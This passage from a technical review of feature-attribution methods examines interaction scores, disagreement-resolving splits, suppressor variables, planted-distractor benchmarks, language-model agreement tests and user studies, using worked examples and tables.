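The researchers also tested whether low-scoring inputs were really unimportant. In a version of remove-and-retrain, they hid every input that scored no higher than the highest control input and retrained the network on the rest. The retrained networks were more accurate than a truth table applied to the visible inputs, by between 22 percentage points (integrated gradients) and 54 (Grad-CAM++).

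Some of this gap could come from guessing. If the inputs to an AND are hidden, the answer is probably 0. Allowing for such guesses reduces the gap to between 4 points for feature permutation and 21 for Grad-CAM. Schwenke and Atzmueller doubt that guessing explains the gap, because they balanced the classes in the training data. They think the pattern of hidden inputs reveals the answer, which is the weakness of remove-and-retrain described earlier.

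Full DCA tests this more directly. The researchers hid inputs that scored below the average for the case, or below a fraction of that average, so that control inputs could stay visible. They then looked for cases that had the same visible gate inputs but received different answers from the retrained network. Only the control inputs could distinguish such cases. For example, G might score highly, and so stay visible, only when the answer was "yes".

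This happened in 6% of cases for KernelSHAP and 31% for LRP. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP rarely showed the effect on the simpler datasets, but every method showed it on the four-valued inputs with XOR as the top gate. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) conclude in the published version of that study, *Evaluating Interpretability using Logical Relations*, that the effect makes interpretations unreliable.

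Full DCA is stronger evidence of a problem than NIB. If the network ignores G, an exact Shapley value for G is always zero and carries no information about the answer. But the cut-off can still create a leak. If the scores add up to the "yes" output minus its average, their sum is negative in "no" cases. The average score is then below zero, so a control input with a score of exactly zero stays visible in "no" cases and disappears in "yes" cases. This could affect methods such as SHAP-IQ, whose negative scores the researchers left unchanged.

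Minimal DCA is weaker evidence because it concerns gate inputs that don't matter in a particular case. As the earlier AND example showed, such an input can correctly receive a nonzero score.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

A single score per input cannot show whether two inputs work together or replace each other. With a reference of (0, 0), AND and OR both receive (½, ½) from integrated gradients and Shapley values. A separate score for the pair can distinguish them. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, start from the effect of adding both inputs, minus the effects of adding each alone:

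v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

Here v is the output when only the listed inputs are present. For the three gates with both inputs on, this gives:

| Gate | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

A positive pair score means that the inputs' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. For OR, either input can replace the other, and the score of −1 removes the resulting double credit. For XOR, the score of −2 cancels both separate effects. These scores are also coefficients in the smooth formulas.

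The pair scores account for the entire disagreement in the gate table. Occlusion gives each input its separate effect plus the whole pair score, while the Shapley value includes only half the pair score, so the two methods differ by ½ for AND, −½ for OR and −1 for XOR. *GRANITE* proves more generally that if two explanations remove inputs in the same way and differ only in how they count interactions, the difference between them is a weighted sum of the interactions. On a small truth table, a researcher can calculate the expected difference in advance, and any deviation from it is an error.

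With more than two inputs, a pair score depends on which other inputs are present. For example, a three-input gate might output 1 only when exactly one input is on. For any two of its inputs, the pair score is −2 when the third is off and 1 when the third is on. The Shapley interaction index averages these to −½, so it doesn't show either value. A full description also needs a score for all three inputs together, which is 3. Schwenke and Atzmueller likewise conclude that explaining an XOR of n inputs requires scores for groups of up to n inputs.

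Fumagalli and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several ways to average the pair scores, none of which has become standard. The computation needed for exact scores also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. SHAP-IQ estimates the scores for any of these averages from random subsets of the inputs and uses each run of the network to update every score. The estimates are right on average and become more precise with more samples.

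SHAP-IQ's poor result on ANDOR is weak evidence against pair scores, because the researchers had to reduce them to one score per input to calculate NIB. They took the largest value in each input's row of the score table. For the gate scores above, this gives every input of every gate a score of 1, which removes the differences that the pair scores show.

They also used the scores to classify cases. They averaged each score over all cases with a given input value, or a given pair of values, and added up the averages for each class. Using pairs raised agreement with the network for all 14 methods, from 50% to 63% for integrated gradients and from 60% to 76% for attention weights. However, most methods produce only one score per input, which the researchers copied into every pair. For those methods, the improvement must come from averaging over pairs of values, since the copied scores contain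 no new information about any single case.

### Regions where the explanations agree

*GRANITE* removes disagreement by changing the data over which the methods average. Its main example is

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If a method averages over X₂, the effect of X₁ is zero. If it keeps X₂ at its actual value, the effect is 3x₁x₂. When X₂ is always 1, both methods give 3x₁, and when it is always −1, both give −3x₁. Splitting the data by X₂ therefore removes the disagreement.

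The algorithm finds such splits with a decision tree. It tries up to a set number of cut-offs for each input, recalculates both explanations within the two resulting groups and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It repeats this in each group until it reaches a maximum depth or the groups become too small. Finally, it undoes splits that do little to reduce the disagreement.

For example, two methods disagreed about the effect of the hour in hourly records of bicycle rentals. The algorithm split the data by working day and hour. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, which explained much of the disagreement. In tests with three types of model, 26% to 30% of this kind of disagreement remained after one split, and 3% to 4% remained after three levels of splits. When the methods differed instead in how they handled correlated inputs, 2%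 to 16% remained after three levels.

The same approach works on XOR. Suppose all four input combinations are equally common, and we want to explain the output when both inputs are on. Averaging over x₂ gives x₁ an effect of 0, because the average output is ½ whether or not we know that x₁ is on. Keeping x₂ on gives x₁ an effect of −½, because the output is 0 and would average ½ if x₁ varied. If we use only the two cases with x₂ on, both methods give x₁ a score of −½.

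In that group, x₂ scores zero with both methods because it never varies. Its role appears only in the rule that defines the group. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that x₂ does not matter, so the scores are useful only together with that rule.

Agreement within a group also doesn't show that either method was wrong before the split, because the split changes what both methods compare. Enough splits guarantee agreement, because nothing varies in a group with only one case, so every score is zero. *GRANITE* limits this by requiring at least 20 cases per group by default, and acknowledges that gradual effects may require too many groups for the results to be readable.

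Even in clean logical data, the number of groups needed to remove all disagreement can grow quickly. For example, a function of six on/off inputs might output 1 when an odd number of them are on. Any two inputs that can vary still interact, so removing all disagreement means fixing five of the six. That requires 32 groups of two cases each, and a table of 32 rules is not much easier to read than the original 64 rows.

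## Adding irrelevant inputs back to see what changes

A method can do well on clean data without explaining the network. For example, if a network adds up its three inputs and the reference value is zero, the correct relevance scores at (1, 2, 3) are (1, 2, 3). A program that ignores the network and returns the input gets them right. If we add a fourth input that the network ignores and set it to 5, the program gives it the highest score, a false alarm that could not occur on clean data.

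### The paired test

The remedy is to run the same task with the same methods, settings and measures, once on data with no irrelevant inputs and once with a single kind of irrelevant input added. This avoids the ambiguity of Koenen and Wright's reversal, where irrelevant inputs and a new measure were introduced at the same time.

The added input can be random and unrelated to everything else. It can share noise with a relevant input, which makes it a suppressor. It can also be conspicuous, such as a bright logo that appears equally often in every class. Each kind of input needs its own run, because a method may ignore random inputs and still highlight logos.

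Retraining with the extra input may change what the network computes. If the input is random, the researcher can separate this change from errors in the explanation method by first adding the input to the network trained on clean data, with all the new input's weights set to zero. This network computes the same function as before, so the gradient, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values of the original inputs cannot change, and the new input must score zero. If KernelSHAP's scores change, the cause is its sampling, since every added input doubles the number of combinations it has to cover. Any further change after retraining probably comes from the network, which the researcher can check by varying the new input and watching the output.

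### Earlier tests with planted distractions

Several benchmarks had already put irrelevant material into images, though not always in pairs. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, where one half of each image holds a handwritten digit and the other an uninformative patch. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both halves, but they highlighted only the digit when it was always in the same half. This suggests that a position can score highly in one image because it matters in others.

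*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SMERF, which varies how complicated the network's reasoning is. Methods did worse when the answer depended on several objects than when it depended on one. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) reassigned the labels of real photographs so that a network could be accurate only by relying on a planted change, such as a watermark. Saliency maps still attributed much of the network's output to the rest of the picture.

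A method's results on the CLEVR-XAI scenes described earlier depended strongly on its settings. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) cite those results as evidence that the usual all-zero reference may be a poor choice for integrated gradients.

### A suppressor worked by hand

Suppressors raise a harder problem, because the network has a good reason to use them. Suppose a first sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the noise:

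x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The model outputs x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Suppose the signal is 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Someone guessing the signal from x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, from x₁ alone 84% of the time, and from both inputs 100% of the time.

At (3, 1), the noise is 1 and the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input gives (3, −1). Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same scores because the model is linear, but researchers disagree about whether x₂ should get a score at all.

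This dataset is clean because both inputs affect the answer. With x₁ fixed at 3, the correct signal is 2 if x₂ is 1 and −2 if x₂ is 5. Unlike in the earlier clean datasets, the inputs are not independent. A suppressor can cancel noise only if it shares that noise with another input, so data with independent inputs can't be used to test for suppression.

### Whether the suppressor deserves a score

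In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish the inputs that influence the model, here x₁ and x₂, from those statistically related to the answer, here only x₁. They argue that an explanation should mark only the second kind as important. In their medical example, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of its marker differs between them, so an accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high importance score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

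*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to the main uses of explanations. An expert who checks a model against medical knowledge may reject a good model because the explanation highlights something unrelated to the disease. A scientist looking for causes may follow a false lead. Someone who wants to change a real-world outcome may change the suppressor, which has no effect on it.

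They also question whether a model like x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂. If the noise rises from 1 to 5, x₂ rises with it and x₁ rises from 3 to 7, so the output stays at 2. Across the data, the output is independent of x₂. But if someone changes only x₂ from 1 to 5, the output falls to −2. Both results are true, and they differ because x₁ changes with the noise in the first case and stays fixed in the second.

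The case for scoring x₂ applies when x₁ stays fixed while x₂ changes. If the second sensor breaks and reports 0, the output at our point rises from 2 to 3, so an engineer can correctly see from the score of −1 that the model depends on that sensor. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls such scores "true to the model" and recommends them for most explanations, where the aim is to explain the model itself. Interventional Shapley values are scores of this kind, and they again give (3, −1) here.

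Chen and colleagues compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on a model of loan defaults. When they set hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring inputs to the average, the predicted risk fell much faster with interventional values. That result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model an input's interventional score is the change in the prediction when that input is set to its average. When they instead wanted to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response, conditional values found more of them.

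However, conditional Shapley values do not solve the suppressor problem. At (3, 1), the expected signal is 1.81 given x₁ alone, 0 given x₂ alone, and 2 given both. Averaging over the two orders of adding the inputs gives scores of 1.91 for x₁ and 0.09 for x₂. At (−1, −3), the signal is also 2, but the expected signal given x₁ alone is negative. The scores are then 0.54 for x₁ and 1.46 for x₂, so the suppressor gets most of the credit.

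### What each method gives the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general version, in which the two inputs have correlated noise. In the best linear model, the suppressor's weight is −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight of the informative input, where c is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With their example values (c = 0.8, σ₁² = 0.8, σ₂² = 0.5), this ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the input that carries the signal, and keeping only the top-scoring inputs would not remove it.

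The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both common versions of SHAP gave the suppressor nonzero scores whenever the noise was correlated. The published formula for integrated gradients wrongly squares the inputs, but the corrected formula still gives the suppressor a nonzero score unless the suppressor equals its reference value.

Removal tests can't settle the dispute either, because methods do better on them by scoring suppressors. In our example, dropping x₂ leaves the noise in the output and raises the average squared error from 0 to 4. Wilming and colleagues conclude that such tests share the flaw of the methods they evaluate. That follows only if scoring a suppressor is a flaw, and it isn't one for someone who wants to know what the model depends on.

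Some methods do give the suppressor zero. The pattern method scores each input by its covariance with the model's output over the dataset, which is 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use knowledge of cause and effect instead. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose in a patient who has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

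Diabetes is coded 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't. A glucose reading of 149 is typical of a diabetic patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrates, but also of a healthy patient who ate 160 grams. Given the reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates appear to lower the risk. The causal version measures what would happen if someone intervened to set the other inputs to their values. Setting the glucose level breaks its link to diabetes, so carbohydrates no longer provide any information about the disease and get a value of zero.

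The table compares these scores for our example at (3, 1), treating x₂ as a cause of x₁.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients from zero | 3 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 3 | −1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| Causal version of Shapley values | 1.91 | 0 |
| Pattern method (one score for the whole dataset) | 4 | 0 |

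The causal scores no longer add up to the output of 2. Computing them also requires a correct diagram of causes, which users of real data often lack.

### Why one-at-a-time relevance is too narrow

In a balanced XOR, the two inputs together determine the answer, but knowing only one leaves the chance of an output of 1 at one half. A rule that every important input must be related to the answer by itself would therefore make both inputs unimportant. The pattern method gives both a score of zero.

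Martin and Haufe accept that judging inputs one at a time misses interactions, but they illustrate this with the product of two on/off inputs, when XOR would have been a correct example. They state that neither input is informative alone, but the product is an AND, so learning that one input is on makes an output of 1 more likely.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to keep the benefits of the pattern method for models with interactions. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does, and then measures how each input varies with that linear model's output in nearby data. They test the idea on an XOR-like function with a suppressor:

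f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

where x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The answer depends on the signals s₁ and s₂, and x₃ only cancels the noise d. At (2, 1, 1), the gradient is (2, 1, −1), so x₃ gets a score. PatternLocal gives it zero, because the noise in x₁, x₂ and x₃ cancels in the covariance.

The proof assumes that concentrating on nearby data leaves the covariances unchanged. This is approximately true for a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently, and PatternLocal's scores become proportional to the weights it is meant to correct. The width of the neighbourhood therefore determines how much of the suppressor's score PatternLocal removes.

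In the suppressor example, the correct contribution of x₂ to the output is −1, but this does not mean that x₂ is related to the signal. In a paired test, the researcher should calculate this contribution beforehand and count only departures from it as errors. A separate measure can record how often the scores would mislead someone looking for inputs related to the answer.

### XAI-TRIS

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) added suppressors to image data. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. The network has to classify each image using a T shape, an L shape or both. There are four tasks and three backgrounds: independent random pixels (white noise), smoothed white noise, and photographs.

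Smoothing creates suppressors by making neighbouring background pixels similar. A pixel just outside the shape is then correlated with the noise inside it, so a network can use that pixel to remove some of the noise, even though the pixel alone is unrelated to the class.

The researchers generated 40,000 images for each combination. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all four tasks, and a logistic regression on the linear task only. They adjusted the strength of the shape relative to the background until the models reached an average accuracy of at least 80%. The table gives the resulting strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of the convolutional network. Each cell lists the values for white noise, smoothed noise and photographs, in that order.

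| Task | What determines the class | Strength of the shape | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at the top left or L at the bottom right | 0.03, 0.02, 0.1 | 90.1%, 99.9%, 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background | 0.64, 0.04, 0.3 | 100%, 98.5%, 91.3% |
| Moving shapes | T or L, in any position and rotation | 0.575, 0.375, 0.6 | 100%, 100%, 99.9% |
| XOR | Whether T and L are both bright or both dark, or differ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 100%, 100%, 100% |

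They ran sixteen attribution methods, including LIME, LRP, integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP. They also ran four simple baselines that don't use the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. Their measures included the share of the total score inside the shapes and how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the shapes.

No method was best overall. Scores were usually less accurate on smoothed noise than on white noise. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, an edge detector, beat nearly every attribution method on the moving-shapes and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the pattern method to neural networks, did well on the linear task but worse when the shapes moved.

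These results are weaker evidence about suppressors than they seem, because the strength of the shape changed along with the background. In the multiplicative task, the shape's strength was sixteen times lower for smoothed noise than for white noise. Only the XOR task used the same strength for both, so its comparison is the only one close to a proper paired test.

The edge detector succeeds because smoothing removes sharp edges from the background, so most of the edges left belong to the shapes. A high score on this benchmark therefore need not reflect anything about the network.

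The ground truth is defined by the shapes, so a method loses points for reporting a background pixel even if the network really uses that pixel to cancel noise. Clark and colleagues intend this because they think methods should not credit suppressors. Yet their XOR task does not meet the statistical criterion they cite to support this view. Each shape is bright in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is related to the class. The shapes count as relevant only because the researchers built the task around them.

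### Whether salience drives the scores

If an edge detector can match attribution methods, perhaps those methods also respond mainly to what stands out in an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this in February 2026 with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a pale, translucent watermark to some of them and trained the same kind of convolutional network in three settings:

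- In the confounded setting, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced setting, half of each had it.
- In the no-watermark setting, none did.

The confounded networks clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar test images to 0.79 on balanced ones. AUROC measures how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If attribution scores reflect what a network has learned, the watermark's scores should be much higher for these networks than for the balanced ones.

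The researchers measured the relative importance of the watermark as

(average absolute score inside the watermark) / (average absolute score over the whole image)

They applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without a watermark. The table gives the averages for cat images with a watermark. Without the watermark, the averages were between 0.99 and 1.24.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
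|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The Laplace edge detector scored 1.79 on the same images. Adding a watermark thus raised the relative importance of the watermark area in every setting, with only a small difference between confounded and balanced networks. A user who saw a highlighted watermark could not infer that the network had learned to use it as a shortcut.

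Clark and colleagues report that the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance, while the training setting explained at most 3% when only the confounded and balanced settings were compared. With all three settings included, training explained 8% to 31%. The calculation also mixes images with and without a watermark, which adds a lot of variation unrelated to training. For watermarked cats alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. These shares are still modest for networks that differ so much in their use of the watermark.

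The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark. These scores may be partly faithful, because an unfamiliar object can disturb a network. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the images had a watermark. The researchers did not report how much adding a watermark changed each network's output. That measurement would help to show how much of a score comes from the network's reaction and how much from the method's error.

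Another of their experiments points to a more specific cause than visual salience. They reversed the colour coding, so that 1 meant dark and 0 bright, and retrained the networks. The pictures were the same and accuracy barely changed, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

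The reference value of zero can explain the reversal, but visual salience can't, because the watermark stood out just as much. As in the random-weights test, pixels near zero tend to score low with methods that multiply by the input, here Gradient SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP-ε. A pale watermark is far from zero with the usual coding but close to it with the reversed coding. For these methods, much of the apparent preference for bright objects comes from using black as the reference.

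A companion experiment on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles changed the lightness of whole images. All the methods except deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness in brighter images, regardless of what the networks had learned. This result fits the same explanation.

The study is also limited because it used one network design per experiment and the default settings of each method. The researchers did not control the other information in the photographs, so the animals may have scored higher than the watermark in some images. The results are therefore good evidence against using these default heatmaps to detect shortcuts in such networks, but weaker evidence that salience drives explanations in general.

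### Language models and the subject of a verb

Another way to know which inputs matter is to use text, where grammar often determines them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural to agree with its subject, "keys", and "cabinet" doesn't affect it. Arras and colleagues used this rule to test relevance methods on two sizes each of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. They collected about 29,000 sentences from real text and identified the subject of each verb with a grammar-analysis program.

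For each sentence, they explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb. A good explanation should give the verb's subject a high score. They compared the gradient and gradient times input with three methods that divide the output among the words. Two were the versions of LRP for transformers mentioned earlier, one with fixed attention weights and the other, AttnLRP, without. The third, ALTI-Logit, splits the output among the network's layers and traces the attention layers' shares back to individual words.

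The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) in the smaller model of each family.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 87% | 69% |
| LRP, attention fixed | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

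ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on LLaMA-3, and the same was true of the larger models. The ranking depended on the model family, for reasons the researchers could not explain, so a result from one family is a poor guide to another. Gradient times input did no better than chance on the smaller GPT-2, although it equals one version of LRP on simple ReLU networks. The two methods differ in language models because LRP treats attention and normalisation differently from the ordinary gradient.

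Even the best methods gave the subject no more than 41% of their positive relevance. Some of the relevance they gave to other words may be correct, because the ground truth includes only the subject, which the verb must agree with, and a model can use other clues. In "these keys are", for example, the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural.

An error in the ground truth can also look like an error in the method. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence as the ground truth, even when it belonged to a different verb. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on the smaller GPT-2, on a scale where 1 means the subject always ranks first. With the correct subjects, it scored 0.81.

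The choice of measure had a similar effect. One measure counted a score as correct if it was positive for the subject, or zero or negative for any other word. Random scores got 0.50 on it, while AttnLRP got between 0.33 and 0.41. Arras and colleagues blame the measure, because the methods don't require irrelevant words to score zero or less. The gradient got 0.04 on BERT because they used its size, which is never negative, so the measure treated every word as marked relevant and counted only the subject's score as correct.

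This benchmark measures false alarms, but it is not a paired test, because each sentence already contains its own irrelevant words. Researchers could create a pair by explaining the same model's prediction of "are" after "The keys" and after "The keys to the cabinet". If "cabinet" gets a high score, they can replace it with "cabinets" and see whether the model's preference for "are" changes. If it does, the model responds to the distracting word, and a nonzero score for that word may be faithful even though it is grammatically irrelevant.

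## Checking what users take the scores to mean

A reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct score, such as the suppressor's −1. The mistake comes from how the reader interprets the score, not from the method or the network, so better computation cannot prevent it. The researcher has to write down what the reader takes a score to mean and check that against the model.

### Five common readings

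Our function f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃ is enough to test five common readings of the scores. At (1, 2, 3), the gradient is (2, 3, 2) and occlusion to zero gives (2, 6, 6). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (2, 3, 3) with a baseline of zero and (0, 2, 3) with a baseline of (1, 1, 1).

| Reading | A case where it fails | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A high score means the input mattered | At (1, 0, 3), x₂ has the highest gradient, 3, but contributes nothing | Occlusion, for removing one input |
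| Zero means the input did not matter | Integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1) gives x₁ zero, but raising x₁ always raises f | Occlusion, for that one replacement only |
| The sign says which way to change the input | At (1, −2, −3), x₂ scores 3 from zero, but raising it lowers f | The gradient, for small changes |
| Equal scores mean equal importance | From zero, x₂ and x₃ both score 3, but raising x₂ by one adds 3 and raising x₃ by one adds 2 | Occlusion, for equal losses on removal |
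| Scores can be compared across cases | Scaling each case separately changes the score of x₁ when its contribution stays the same | Unscaled relevance scores with one fixed reference |

Schwenke and Atzmueller's expectations for the ANDOR data are mostly versions of the first two readings.

The third reading is the easiest to miss because it is correct whenever all the inputs are positive. At (1, −2, −3) the output is still 8, and with a baseline of zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values each give the same scores as at (1, 2, 3). But raising x₂ from −2 to −1 now lowers the output from 8 to 5. The score of 3 is half of what x₂ and x₃ jointly add to the output, and it doesn't measure the effect of changing x₂ further. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −3, which gives the right direction.

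The fifth reading fails because of scaling. At (1, 4, 6) the output is 26, and integrated gradients from zero gives (2, 12, 12), so x₁ contributes 2, as it does at (1, 2, 3). But if the software scales each heatmap so that its highest score is 1, the score of x₁ drops from 0.67 at (1, 2, 3) to 0.17 at (1, 4, 6). A reader comparing the two heatmaps would think x₁ had become less influential, though only the other inputs changed.

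### What complete and linear scores leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some of these readings can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

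A model f with one input shows why. If the reference value is 0 and the actual value is 1, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between or near those values.

| Model | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0 |
| 4x − 3x² | 1 | −2 |
| x² − x | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and has to say whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. The models x and 4x − 3x² both give this score, but the increase would raise the output of the first and lower that of the second. A user who relies on the score alone must treat the two models alike. If they answer "raise" with probability p, they are right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, which averages to 1/2, the same as a coin toss. A score of zero is no more informative, since it fits both a model that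 ignores x and one whose output is rising at that point.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near a case, finding inputs the model should not be using, and telling people what to change to get a different outcome.

The theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about half the time on real networks, or that SHAP computes the wrong number. A reader who knows more about the model can do better than chance. For example, if the model is linear and the reference is zero, dividing an input's score by its value gives the input's exact weight.

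The theorem is about what readers can't infer from the scores of methods that satisfy its two requirements, as integrated gradients and exact Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

Other methods can answer the same questions. The gradient, for example, distinguishes all the models in the table that share a score, because it measures the effect of a small change. But it can mislead someone who plans a large change. For 4x − 3x², the negative slope at x = 1 correctly indicates that lowering x slightly raises the output, but lowering x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

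Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant changes, which can work better than many complicated attribution methods. For our function, someone who wants to know what happens if x₂ rises from 2 to 3 can compute f(1, 3, 3) = 11 without using any scores. However, repeated runs can miss a sudden change between the tested values, and they require a lot of computation when many inputs change together.

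### The same method on three tasks

Theorems and small functions show which readings can fail, but experiments with people are needed to find out which ones they adopt. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether heatmaps helped them to predict an image classifier's answers. There were three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
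- Leaves from two plant families that participants could not tell apart by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused.

Participants studied five training images in each of three rounds, with one kind of heatmap or none. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answer for seven new images, shown without heatmaps so that the heatmaps could not reveal the answer. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group that saw no heatmaps, so a value of 1 means no benefit. A control group saw maps of what stands out in the image, made without the classifier.

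| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on huskies and wolves but for first on leaves. With about 30 people per group, the gap between 1.10 and 1.13 on leaves is too small to rank the methods. Better evidence that usefulness depends on the task is that the gradient was significantly better than no heatmap on leaves but not on huskies and wolves. This may be because Grad-CAM marks broad regions, which suits a background, while the gradient marks the fine detail that distinguishes leaves.

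No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues used the deletion test to check whether the heatmaps for this task were less faithful, and found no pattern that could explain the failure. They favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which regions mattered to the classification but not what about them mattered. Knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help much if both foxes have ears and the reader can't tell whether their shape, size or colour made the difference. Across the methods and tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. That fits the explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

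### Images whose relevant features are known

Nobody knows exactly what Colin and colleagues' classifiers used. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this problem by generating their images with the Two4Two program. Each image shows an abstract animal made of eight blocks, either a "Peeky", with one pair of legs moved inwards, or a "Stretchy", with that pair moved outwards. The researchers also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the class, and left the background and posture unrelated to it.

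They then changed one attribute at a time to measure how much the trained network used each one. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer in 41.7% of images. Changing the colour did so in 7.1%, the block shape in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%.

The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after the researchers excluded those who misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Each participant used one of three aids to judge whether five attributes were relevant to the network. The simplest was a grid of images sorted by the network's output. Another showed counterfactuals, versions of an image altered step by step to change the output. The third showed automatically discovered concepts, groups of images with a highlighted region that the network treats similarly. The study did not test attribution methods, but the concept images raise the same question of how people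 interpret a highlight.

| Aid | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

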